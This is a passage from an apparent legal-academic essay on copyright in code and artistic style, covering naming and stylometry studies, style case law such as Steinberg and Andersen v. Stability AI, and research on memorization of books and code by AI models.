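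Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Developers Choose Names*. They described programming scenarios to 234 students and professional developers and asked them to name variables, constants, data structures and functions. Most were native Hebrew speakers fluent in English, and some read the scenario in Hebrew so that its wording would not suggest English names. When the English description of a credit-card scheme used the word "benefit", nearly everyone who read it put that word in the name, while readers of the Hebrew version also came up with "treat", "gift" and "bonus".

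The researchers then estimated the chance that two developers would pick the same name. If a fraction *p*₁ of people choose one name, *p*₂ another, and so on, that chance is

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

Of the 35 people who read the Hebrew version, 28 gave the same name to a data structure describing a maze, and the other seven each gave a different one. The chance that two answers match is therefore (28/35)² + 7 × (1/35)², or about 65%, the highest figure in the study. The lowest was about 2.5%, and the median over 47 questions was 6.9%. Even that may be too high, because the formula counts each answer as matching itself. For a question with 44 answers, removing those self-matches lowers a result of 6.9% to about 4.7%.

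Most of these names were for a program's central objects, but people also rarely chose the same names for small local variables, the kind Duan cares about. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) gave participants code with single letters in place of its variable names, much like the lettered cylinder function, and asked for better names. In one experiment, 71 people worked on a program the researchers had written to score a dairy company's quiz. In another, 45 people worked on three short functions from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The median chance of a match was 6.0%.

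People differed in what they chose to mention as well as in the words they used. For the number of points a correct quiz answer earns, 95% included the idea of a score, but some attached it to the question and others to the answer. Only some specified that the answer had to be correct.

On the scale that Scheffler and colleagues use, a one-in-fourteen chance of a match counts as nearly four bits. A hundred such names, if the programmer chose each independently, would carry about as much information as a 33-word passage of English. This figure is rough, and a programmer's names are not independent. But it suggests that a long program with carefully chosen names easily meets the low standard for originality, and that someone whose program matches most of those names probably copied them.

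It also matters who chooses the names. In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) studied public GitHub projects created between 2015 and September 2025 in six programming languages. They described the names in each project with 27 numbers, such as their average length and the share that join words with underscores, and calculated how far apart projects of the same age were on these measures. Among Python projects, the average distance was 19.7% smaller for those begun in the third quarter of 2025 than for those begun in early 2023. The distance also fell recently in the other languages, though less regularly.

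Projects whose change notes mentioned an AI tool tended to have longer names. Python function names, for example, averaged 16.0 characters in those projects and 13.7 in the rest. Tamura and Tsugawa do not claim that AI caused the convergence. They also measured the form of names rather than the words in them, so two projects could look alike without sharing a single name. In five of the six languages, projects whose owners had worked with each other, or with the same people, still resembled each other more than projects by strangers did.

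### After renaming

Spacing is a weaker basis for protection than naming. Many teams run automatic formatters, such as the one that comes with the Go language, which rewrite a program's layout in a standard form. Any choices in that layout are then those of the formatter's designers. Company style guides also reduce variety in names, comments and phrasing. Duan takes the guides as evidence that programmers have individual habits that firms want to restrain. That seems right, but a program written under a strict guide contains fewer of those habits.

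Renaming is a more serious problem because it is so easy. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) wrote a tool that removes comments and type notes from Python code, standardizes the layout, and renames local variables `v_0`, `v_1` and so on. They applied it to more than 3,000 short programs written by twelve AI models, and the programs passed their tests at the same rate as before. So nearly everything on Duan's list can be removed without affecting people who only run a program. People who maintain it lose a good deal, but an AI tool can give them new, readable names, which someone would have had to write by hand in 1994.

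Duan expects his theory to change little in practice. Someone who copies source code literally takes all its communicative elements and so still infringes. Some of these elements, such as the order of subroutines, remain after renaming unless the copier changes them too. Samuelson thinks copyright in software is very thin, but would still let it stop people who disguise a copy by changing variable names or rearranging instructions.

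Her rule is hard to fit into Duan's theory. Once the copier has replaced every communicative element, the finished program contains nothing that Duan would protect. To hold the copier liable, a court would have to protect the functional remainder or rely on the complete copy that the copier started from. An AI model's user may never have made such a copy. Models can also reproduce what a piece of training code does in text that does not resemble the original, which is called functional memorization.

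Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) found in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* that renaming does not remove the programmer from the program, which suggests that names and layout do not hold most of a programmer's individuality. They collected C and C++ solutions from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so that differences between programs would come from the programmers and not the tasks. Using 250 contestants who had all solved the same nine problems, they trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on eight solutions from each person and tested whether it could identify who wrote the ninth. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing. With 1,600 contestants it was still right about 93% of the time.

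The classifier could use clues from a program's layout, its words, and its syntax, meaning how its parts nest inside one another, as when a loop contains a test that contains another loop. Out of about 120,000 possible clues, 928 proved useful. Of those, 1% concerned layout and 44% concerned syntax. In a test with 62 programmers, accuracy was 97.7% with every clue, 96.1% with syntax alone and 88.9% without syntax. The categories overlap somewhat, since some of the syntactic clues include words from the code.

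Some syntactic habits, such as a preference for one of two equivalent kinds of loop, are probably communicative in Duan's sense. Writing unusually long functions is not, because the division into subroutines affects the computer. His theory therefore seems to leave unprotected much of what identifies a programmer. Contestants who could solve harder problems were also easier to identify, so programmers' styles may become more distinctive with skill. But the evidence comes from contest entries of about 70 lines, each by one person. Programmers who work for years on a team with a style guide might be much harder to tell apart.

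Traces of a programmer's style can remain even after code is compiled. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, 2015) identified programmers from compiled programs and warned that those who want to stay anonymous need extreme countermeasures.

Researchers have since used similar methods on code that no person wrote. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, trained a classifier on 50,000 programs from 20 AI models that identified the right model 88.5% of the time. It still worked after they removed comments and scrambled names. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) applies the same idea to 32,000 C programs from eight models. Barkhordar and Thapa's classifier could still tell most pairs of models apart after their tool had stripped and renamed everything. A recognizable style is therefore poor evidence of originality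 in the legal sense, which requires that a person made the choices.

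## Artistic style, between idea and expression

Style here means the recurring manner of a maker or a school, recognizable across works that share no particular content. A classifier can recognize programmers by habits that run through everything they write, and readers recognize an illustrator's drawings in much the same way.

Her style is the combination of high viewpoint, broken ink line, blank faces and patch of orange that carries over when she draws a different place. It is easy to confuse with other things in her pictures. The crowded street is a subject, and the broken line by itself is a technique that any student could practise. The composition of one drawing, such as a market square with eleven stalls and an orange umbrella near the fountain, belongs to that drawing alone. Her signature identifies her as the artist, but a forger could put it on a picture in a different style.

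Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, notes that "style" can mean a genre such as pointillism, one artist's manner, or the look of a single picture. He defines it as the cumulative effect of many separate expressive choices by a particular artist. A viewer can perceive that effect without being able to list the choices. Most people see that the *Mona Lisa* and a Seurat differ in style, even if they don't know the word "sfumato".

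### The picture and the act of making it

On the usual account, subject is what artists show and style is how they show it. Some versions define style as a way of doing something. Buccafusco's *Copyrighting Style* (Journal of the Copyright Society, 2025) quotes the art historian Ernst Gombrich, who defined style as any distinctive way of performing an act or making an object. It also cites the philosopher Jenefer Robinson, who describes literary style as a way of doing things such as describing people or portraying a landscape.

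Nelson Goodman, another philosopher, argued in 1975 that the division between what is said and how it is said is faulty. Two historians who describe the same period, one through its wars and the other through its social changes, differ in what they say, yet Goodman counted this as a difference of style. Abstract painting and most music have no subject, so their style cannot be a way of treating one. He also denied that style depends on a conscious choice among several ways of saying the same thing. For him, style consists of features of the work itself that connect it with an artist, a period or a school.

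The illustrator's use of orange fits Goodman's account of style better than the usual account. She puts the colour on whatever the story is about, so any description of the habit has to mention the subject of her pictures.

The two accounts disagree about whether a harbour that an AI model draws in her manner is in her style. If style is a set of features in the picture, the harbour is as much in her style as anything she drew. But if style is a way of acting, the picture only looks as though someone had worked in her way, since perhaps nobody decided that the boat was what mattered.

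The illustrator Hollie Mengert has described this difference. In 2022 a Reddit user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, on 32 of her illustrations and published the result. Sobel found the resemblance striking. Mengert agreed that the model had picked up brush textures, colours and shapes, but she did not see it making decisions she would make, and she denied that it was mimicking her style. She was judging the decisions behind the pictures, while Sobel was judging the pictures themselves. Courts in copyright cases also judge the pictures, because they compare one work with another, and so does a publisher who needs a cover.

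### Cubism and a view of Manhattan

Lawyers often say that nobody can copyright a style. The idea goes back at least to *Baker v. Selden*, a Supreme Court case about bookkeeping. The Court also used drawing as an example, saying that copyright in a book on perspective gives no exclusive right to the drawing methods the book explains, even if they are new.

A federal court in Illinois applied the same principle to modern art in *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972), a dispute over statues of children. The court said that Picasso might have a copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but that any artist may paint any subject in the Cubist manner, including three women, as long as the second painter does not substantially copy Picasso's specific expression.

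Copyright does not protect style, for a practical reason. A US copyright lasts for the author's life plus seventy years and, unlike a patent, requires no examination for novelty. If copyright covered Cubism, its first painter could have stopped everyone else from painting in that style for most of a century. Other courts have followed this reasoning. In *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016), an artist whose paintings used overlapping coloured rays said that Starbucks had taken the "core" of her work, and the court treated this core as unprotected concepts. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors complained that Meta's language model could mimic their writing, and Judge Chhabria answered that style is not copyrightable.

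But *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) came out differently. Saul Steinberg had drawn a *New Yorker* cover that showed a few blocks of Manhattan in detail and shrank the rest of the world to a strip beyond the Hudson. Columbia Pictures advertised its film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that showed the city from the other side and included three of the film's characters and some landmarks that Steinberg had not drawn.

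Judge Stanton ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He said the unprotected idea was a map of the world as a short-sighted egotist would see it. But the poster also shared the illustration's blue wash for the sky, red band at the horizon, childlike spiky lettering, and about four blocks of detail before the drawing thinned out. He called style "one ingredient of 'expression'", and courts have repeated the phrase since.

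Buccafusco counts the courts as about evenly split on whether style is protected, but these two cases conflict less than the slogans suggest. The *Grossman* court was discussing the conventions of a whole school, and it kept liability for anyone who closely copied a particular Cubist picture. Stanton was comparing two pictures that shared a manner and most of a scene. Sobel adds that, under settled law, a combination of elements can be protected even when each element alone is not. A blue wash, a red band, spiky letters and those four blocks may therefore be protected together, even though anyone can use a blue wash.

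One weakness of *Steinberg* is that Stanton relied on the manner being recognizable as one of Steinberg's hallmarks, which suggests that he was protecting a reputation built on many drawings and not only the one cover. Buccafusco objects that a copyright should not broaden as its owner becomes famous. A federal appeals court rejected a similar advantage for famous defendants in the litigation over Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, warning that it would give celebrities a privilege to plagiarize.

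If someone drew the illustrator's market square from the opposite corner, with the same stalls, blank faces and orange umbrella, she could rely on *Steinberg*. The harbour picture is much closer to the Cubist remark, because it imitates only her manner.

Her departures from realism may help her in the first case. In *Franklin Mint v. National Wildlife Art Exchange* (1978), the Third Circuit held that a realistic painting of a cardinal had only a weak copyright, since accuracy limits how an artist can paint a bird, and it contrasted this with an Impressionist's treatment of light. Sobel thinks the court was wrong to treat realism as the absence of style, but he concludes from the case that judges tend to discount details that viewers look through and credit those that viewers look at. A crowd of people without faces is a detail that viewers look at.

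### One picture or a body of work

Style shows most clearly across many works, but a copyright normally covers a single work, so a plaintiff usually has to name a particular picture and show that the defendant's picture is substantially similar to it. In *Todd v. Montana Silversmiths* (2005), a jewellery designer asked the court to consider the "creative gestalt" of her work, and the court found the concept too imprecise for law.

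Judges do not always treat style as unprotected. In *MGM v. American Honda* (1995), the owner of sixteen James Bond films stopped Honda from showing a car commercial with a Bond-like hero, although the commercial was not especially similar to any one scene. Buccafusco points out that somebody else owned two other Bond films. If the style of the series was property, it is hard to say who owned it.

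Sobel tests the one-work rule with a hypothetical artist who has painted 500 portraits. A user asks a model for a new portrait in her manner, and no reasonable jury would find it substantially similar to any single painting. Suppose she has instead published all 500 in a book, and the user asks for page 501 and gets the same image. Sobel argues that a jury could find this image substantially similar to the book as a whole. If so, the artist's rights depend on whether she happened to publish a book.

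The example shows how easily the limits of a "work" can move, but Sobel assumes the main point in dispute when he stipulates that a jury could find the new portrait similar to the book in protected expression. If the two share only a style, collecting 500 portraits in a book does not turn that style into expression. He concedes that a real request for page 501 would often produce only general similarities.

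### The resemblance that lawyers can't describe

Sobel's main argument concerns the test for substantial similarity, which US courts generally apply in two steps. In the Ninth Circuit's version, the court first lists and compares specific features of the two works, with expert help if needed. Then it asks how an ordinary person would respond to each work as a whole. The first step keeps juries from holding a defendant liable just for using the same idea, and it lets judges give reasons for their decisions.

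Listing a work's elements is fairly effective for novels and films, which have plots, characters and dialogue, but judges admit that pictures are harder. In *Mannion v. Coors* (2005), about two photographs of a man in a white T-shirt and heavy jewellery, Judge Kaplan wrote that the line between idea and expression is meaningless for such works, because part of an artist's idea is to show a particular subject in a particular way. Style is harder still, because its effect comes from many small choices working together, and anyone may use each of those choices on its own.

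Generative models extract common features from pictures and apply them to new scenes, including features that have no name. Sobel also notes that the researchers who developed a 2016 method for giving one image the style of another counted it a success if the result "looks like" the style image, and that developers of later models showed people pairs of images and asked which was better. In his account, the models are therefore built to reproduce the similarities that are hardest to analyse in law.

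His example is a user who asks for a princess in an airport in Mengert's style. A defence lawyer would say that Mengert never drew an airport. The case might end at the listing step, before a jury could consider everything her name had added to the picture.

This explains why "you can't copyright style" is poor advice, both for sellers of such pictures and for artists deciding whether to sue. It doesn't show that many of the pictures infringe, and Sobel doesn't claim it does. He says he is describing the law, not defending it. A resemblance can be hard to put into words and still involve only elements that copyright doesn't protect. A court could also get more help than Sobel's account suggests, since the first step allows expert evidence and art historians have a precise vocabulary for line, scale and composition.

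The illustrator's problem is nearly the reverse of Mengert's. Her style is easy to describe, so a judge can list its four features and call each of them an idea. A user can also ask for a harbour seen from above, in broken ink line, with blank faces and one orange boat, and might get something very like her work without typing her name, possibly from a model that never trained on her pictures.

### Requiring both manner and subject

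Buccafusco thinks courts should stop asking whether style is idea or expression, because it is both. He borrows Goodman's view that form and content belong together, and treats a copyrighted work as a single unit of the two. A defendant would infringe only by copying both the formal features of a particular work and the subject its author applied them to.

He finds support in an unpopular precedent, *Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), in which the makers of a children's television programme sued over the McDonaldland characters. The Ninth Circuit wrote that a plaintiff must show that the works are similar in their ideas as well as their expression. It gave the example of a plaster statue of a nude, which neither a painting of a nude nor a statue of a horse could infringe.

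The rule settles many cases quickly. Steinberg would still win, but he could not stop someone from drawing Washington or Beijing in the same way. Jean-Michel Basquiat's estate could not stop an AI picture of Snoop Dogg in his style, because as far as anyone knows Basquiat never painted him. But he did paint his friend Fab 5 Freddy, so a court would have to compare that portrait with an AI picture of Freddy. The illustrator could win a claim over the market square, but not over the harbour.

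The test is clearer than the present law, but it has several problems:

- Someone still has to say what the subject is. If the illustrator's subject is "a crowded public place", the harbour matches it. If it is one particular square, almost nothing does. This is the old difficulty of separating idea from expression, and Buccafusco accepts that some lines will remain hard to draw.
- Goodman's view does not lead to the rule. Someone who agrees that form and content are inseparable could as easily conclude that taking either one damages the work. The better argument for the rule is that it leaves room for other artists, which does not depend on Goodman.
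- Abstract works have no subject, so Buccafusco drops that half of the test for them. A painter in the manner of Jackson Pollock would then have to be careful about form alone, while an imitator of the illustrator could escape by changing the scene. It is odd to give the abstract painter more protection for a manner.

The suit by EVOX, the car-photograph company, would be an awkward case for the test. According to PayAuthors, Stability AI describes the "look" in dispute as white backgrounds, camera height and lighting, and a hearing on the motions to dismiss is due on 11 January 2027. Because there are only so many models of car, a user may ask for one that EVOX has photographed and get both its subject and its look. Buccafusco's rule might therefore help a company with a plain house style more than an illustrator with a personal one. EVOX would still have to show that its plain photographs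 contain enough original expression, and a thin copyright protects only against nearly identical copies.

### What the artists allege in *Andersen*

The first class action by artists against image-generation companies, filed in January 2023, should eventually test some of these arguments. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarizes the claims of ten artists, including Sarah Andersen, Karla Ortiz and Grzegorz Rutkowski. They allege that Stability AI and others trained Stable Diffusion on datasets listing billions of images scraped from the web, including their own, and that the model can therefore produce pictures "in the style" of their work.

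They also accuse Midjourney of using artists' names as advertising. Its chief executive posted a list of 4,700 artists whose styles he said the product could produce, and the company's public "showcase" included pictures that users had made with some of the plaintiffs' names.

In October 2023 Orrick had dismissed everything except the claim that Stability copied images for training, but he let the artists amend their complaint. On 12 August 2024 he allowed the copyright claims to proceed against Stability, Midjourney, Runway and DeviantArt. One of the artists' theories is that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy because it contains their works in mathematical form.

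Runway objected that the artists had not identified any output substantially similar to a particular work of theirs. Orrick found the allegations sufficient at that stage, but he did not hold that imitating a style infringes copyright. The artists relied on pictures generated by using their names as prompts, but also on academic papers indicating that the models can reproduce some training images, and on a remark by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed its images into a file that can "recreate" them. The resemblance in style is one piece of evidence of copying, like the unusual method for testing even numbers in the suit over Copilot.

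Orrick permanently dismissed some claims, including those under a law against removing copyright information. He also dismissed the claim closest to the concern about value, that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves, but gave the artists one more chance to rewrite it. In their brief, the artists argued that this claim was mainly about the products' ability to mimic their styles and benefit from their reputations. Orrick found that the complaint itself covered only the use of their works, which made this a copyright claim under another name, and federal law does not allow that.

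Two claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, concern style more directly. In the false endorsement claim, five of the artists say that the list and the showcase would lead people to think the artists had approved the product. Trade dress is a product's overall look when buyers associate it with one source, and in that claim they say that Midjourney's software lets users reproduce the distinctive look of their art.

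Midjourney answered that the artists wanted a monopoly on artistic elements. Judge Orrick agreed that nobody owns "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings", but he let the claim proceed because the artists had alleged specific combinations of features together with the use of their names. He acknowledged a leading treatise's view that courts have almost uniformly refused trademark protection for an artist's style, and left that argument for a fuller record.

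The case now proceeds on the copyright claims against all four companies and the Lanham Act claims against Midjourney, according to PayAuthors, so the unjust enrichment claim is no longer part of it. The parties' opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and their motions for judgment without a trial on 17 June 2027. There is no trial date. Orrick wrote in September that he does not expect to grant further delays.

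### Should there be a right in style?

Trade dress is the nearest thing in US law to a right in style, and artists have occasionally won cases with it. Sobel cites a 1992 case in which a New York federal court temporarily stopped a company from selling pictures that imitated a painter's "Women in Cafés" series. But trade dress protects buyers from confusion, and a publisher who says openly that an AI model generated its picture of a harbour is not misleading anyone about who drew it.

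A broader right would give artists control over style itself. The usual objection is that art develops by imitation. Buccafusco imagines a young painter, Leo, who spends countless hours learning how an older painter, Frida, paints shadows and the light on a field of grain, and then uses what he has learned to paint his hometown in Oregon. Most artistic traditions have encouraged this kind of learning, but a right in style would let Frida sue Leo.

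He also objects that if artists could own a style, they could sell it, as they sell their copyrights. The painter in *Franklin Mint* had sold the copyright in one cardinal painting before he painted the other. He won, but if the buyer had owned his style, he might have had to stop painting birds in it. The illustrator would face the same risk whenever a publisher asked for all rights. Heirs could also keep a style out of use for decades after the death of the only person who had worked in it.

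The objection from imitation is weaker against a rule for companies than against a rule for Leo. He needs years to learn Frida's style and then makes a few paintings a year in it, while a model can produce images in it for thousands of people in an afternoon. A legislature could forbid companies from selling imitations that customers request by an artist's name, without restricting Leo. Such a law would resemble the claims against Midjourney, but artists would not have to prove confusion.

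But a right tied to names would not stop a user who describes the illustrator's four features instead of naming her. To cover that request, the law would have to give her a right in the combination itself. That right would also apply to a student drawing with a pen, unless the law exempted work done by hand, and many illustrators now use software that makes such an exemption difficult to define. Buccafusco's rule avoids the problem by ignoring how a picture was made. He imagines a second Leo who asks a model for a picture of his hometown in Frida's style, and treats him the same as the first.

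The US Copyright Office's 2024 report on digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a real person's voice or appearance, recommended a federal law against unauthorized replicas. Many commenters wanted that law to cover artistic style too. The Office took their concerns seriously but declined, because it saw policy reasons against giving anyone property in a style as such. It also thought existing law offered some remedies, such as an infringement claim when an imitation takes protected expression and a Lanham Act claim when a seller misleads buyers. The Office left room to reconsider if these proved inadequate. These remedies would do little for the illustrator if a publisher used a model to generate the harbour picture and sold it without misleading buyers.

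## What models reproduce from code, text and images

The disputes over the even-number function and the imitated illustrator depend partly on what models do with the works they are trained on. A model might reproduce a work word for word or line for line, write new code that does the same thing as a program in its training data, or produce something new in an author's style. Researchers measure these outcomes in different ways, and evidence of one is poor evidence of another, since a model that can't recite a novel may still imitate the novelist well.

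### Passages from books

Nobody can yet read a memorized passage directly from a model's weights, so researchers usually test for memorization by extraction, which means prompting the model with part of a work and checking whether it produces the rest.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include famous books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

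A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. For each passage, Cooper and colleagues took 50 tokens as the prompt and calculated the chance that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. That chance is a product of fifty probabilities:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the product, *p*, is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book, which makes about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

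A model is very unlikely to reproduce a passage by chance even once in a thousand attempts. For a novel published in 2025, after the training of Meta's models had ended, every passage apart from boilerplate and popular quotations had a probability below one in a quadrillion. The researchers also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could continue only the famous quotations in one Books3 title, such as verses from the King James Bible.

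The table gives results for three models trained on Books3. It covers the first Harry Potter novel and *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Each figure is the share of the book that lies in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
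| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Both sides in the lawsuits can find support in these results. Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of the passages drawn at random from Books3, and developers cite averages like this when they call memorization a rare bug. But the same model memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. It could reproduce less than 2% of the text of most of the 200 books, but more than 10% of many others.

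The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, and it generated the whole book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports a 99.2% match over 304 pages, with most of the differences in formatting or American spelling. Given the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, the model wrote a new story, but it used the hero's name, which was not in the prompt.

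Later tests have raised the estimates. Lemley and Cooper summarize work from 2026 in which many attempts that failed the test for exact copying were near copies, with small differences such as a changed comma. Software that searches for the most likely continuation, instead of choosing tokens partly at random, can often extract a passage with a probability of only 0.1% in a single attempt. Researchers have also extracted long passages of books from commercial systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

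Repetition in the training data is a known cause of memorization, and famous books are quoted all over the web. That probably explains some of the gap in memorization between Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim*. Because of this gap, authors whose books were in the same dataset can have very different claims, and Cooper and colleagues think this will make class actions harder to bring.

Researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion too, but the model is too small to hold most of the images it was trained on. Emad Mostaque, Stability's former chief executive, described squeezing two billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes, as Lemley and Cooper recount. That leaves one or two bytes per image, enough to store a letter or two of text. Any picture the model can reproduce must therefore take up far more than its share of the file. The model is more likely to reproduce a film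 poster that appears on thousands of pages than a drawing that an illustrator posted once on her own site.

### The same behaviour in different code

A program can survive changes that would ruin a novel. Software engineers who search for duplicated code usually sort the duplicates, or clones, into four types, which Roy and Cordy set out in 2007. The function that computes a cylinder's volume shows how they differ:

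| Type | What differs from the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Spacing and comments | The same lines without the comment about the tin |
| II | The names as well | `a`, `b` and `c` in place of `radius`, `height` and `lid` |
| III | Some of the statements | An added line that rejects a negative height |
| IV | The whole way of writing it, while the behaviour stays the same | One line that squares the diameter and multiplies by the height and π/4 |

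In a clone of the first or second type, the changes are mostly to communicative elements, and the method stays the same. A clone of the fourth type may share no wording with the original, so a tool that compares texts will usually miss it.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for clones that such tools miss. A model might write a function that behaves like one in its training data simply because any competent programmer would write it that way, so they compared two versions of the same model. For OLMo 3, an open model, the reference version was saved before a late stage of training that included the code under test, and the target version was saved after it.

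They selected functions of 10 to 50 lines and used an AI model to keep only those with meaningful logic, such as business rules that an owner would want to protect. They aimed for 5,000 functions from each dataset, though the Rust and Go sets yielded fewer. Both versions of the model completed each function from its opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, with no description of what the function did.

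To compare behaviour, the researchers had an AI coding agent invent ten test inputs for every function. The agent ran the original and the two new versions on each input and recorded the results, including errors, files written and changes to stored data. The similarity of an original *x* and a new version *y* is the share of the *N* inputs on which everything matches:

Sim(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) × Σ [Exec(*x*, *I*ₖ) = Exec(*y*, *I*ₖ)]

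Here Exec(*x*, *I*ₖ) is the result of running *x* on input number *k*, and the square bracket equals 1 if the two results are identical and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original function tests whether a number is even by checking the remainder, and the model writes the textbook version that subtracts repeatedly until it reaches 0 or 1. The two agree on eight small whole numbers but differ on 2.5 and 3.5, where the original returns "not even" and the model's version crashes because it never reaches 0 or 1. They agree on eight of ten inputs, so their similarity is 0.8, the threshold at which Meeus and colleagues treat two functions as equivalent. The model's function would probably still not count as memorized, because the reference model could write a test for even numbers too.

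A function counts as functionally memorized if the target model's version matches the original on at least 80% of inputs, the reference model's version does not, and the target model's text has a BLEU score below 0.75 against the original. BLEU measures shared runs of up to four tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. In the researchers' leading example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model produced the same logic in a completely restructured form, with a BLEU score of 0.26, and matched the original on 80% of inputs, while the reference model matched on none.

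Across four models and five programming languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the filtered functions met all three conditions. The rates were 1.0% to 3.4% for the larger OLMo model, 0.7% to 2.8% for the smaller one, and 0.3% to 0.5% for two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. The models had memorized 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word. The two kinds of test mostly flagged different functions. For the larger OLMo model, comparing texts missed 92.2% of the functions flagged by running the code, and 66.9% of the functions flagged by comparing texts did not behave like the original.

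The researchers picked these functions for their distinctive logic and prompted for them with the lines that preceded them in training, so the percentages do not measure how often an ordinary user receives somebody's algorithm. Meeus and colleagues also admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the target model had seen much more new code than just the functions under test. Some of the matches may therefore come from a general improvement at programming.

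They also found that Python functions the larger OLMo model matched in behaviour but not in text had, on average, about 83 programs in the training data with similar logic in different words. Other functions had about 14. This makes it harder to say whose logic the model reproduced, because some of it may be widely shared and the model may have picked it up from dozens of programs at once.

Copyright gives the owner of a function little help when a model reproduces only its behaviour, because the law leaves behaviour free to copy. The researchers worry mainly about companies whose confidential methods for trading or recommendations end up in training data. But a programmer who spent a month on an unusual method could fairly say that the model had taken the valuable part of the work. Samuelson and her co-authors made a similar argument about programs in 1994.

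### An author's manner in new sentences

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares AI and human imitations of well-known authors. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. The writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen in the passage.

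In one condition, three AI models from 2024 worked from the same instructions. In the other, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each one, continuing its training on only that author's books. They left out the passages that the writers and models had to emulate.

Readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose either the better written passage or the one closer to the author's style, judging style against a real excerpt by the author. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates recruited online. Together they made 10,920 choices. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for fine-tuned models come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its odds ratios.

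| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer to the style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

The published odds ratios look larger than the percentages in the table. The 74% appears as 8.16 because the measure divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's. Every win for one is a loss for the other, so the ratio equals the AI's odds squared, and (0.74/0.26)² is about 8.1.

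Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models did this without reusing any training passages verbatim. Overlap with the original text ranged from 0.16 to 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. How much an author had written made almost no difference to the result. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81, compared with about $25,000 for one of the trained writers, although someone would still have to turn the model's raw text into a book. The researchers treat this as evidence of market dilution, the harm from large numbers of competing works that copy nothing.

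The study has limits that matter for the illustrator's case. It compared AI prose with imitations by talented students, not with Atwood's own writing. Each fine-tuned model supplied one passage, so the right-hand column is based on 30 AI passages. General readers hardly agreed on which passages were better. The models are also old, and current ones may need less help than GPT-4o did.

The models may have taken more than style. The summary of what should happen came from a real passage by the author, so the models were writing that author's scene in that author's manner. Under Buccafusco's test of manner plus subject, some of these passages might come close to infringement. Fine-tuning can also bring back memorized text. Lemley and Cooper cite 2026 research in which fine-tuning on some books led models to reproduce other copyrighted books from their earlier training.

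Readers' preferences do not settle whether an imitation resembles a particular work in ways that matter legally. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) presents PSALM, a framework for measuring such resemblance under EU law. Each of its ten evaluators has an AI model compare a source passage with a generated one and give a score. Some evaluators cover writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scene and imagined world, and others cover exceptions such as parody and quotation. The parts of each evaluator carry different weights, so borrowing another author's map, for example, counts for more than having an internally consistent world.

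Scharrenberg and Sun tested their method on a small Llama model, which they fine-tuned on about 500 passages of Dutch literature from before 1900, translated into modern Dutch and English. The model's output resembled the sources to some extent even before fine-tuning, which then raised the similarity on every feature related to infringement. They next applied unlearning, further training meant to suppress particular works, which lowered the similarity scores a good deal but left traces of the style.

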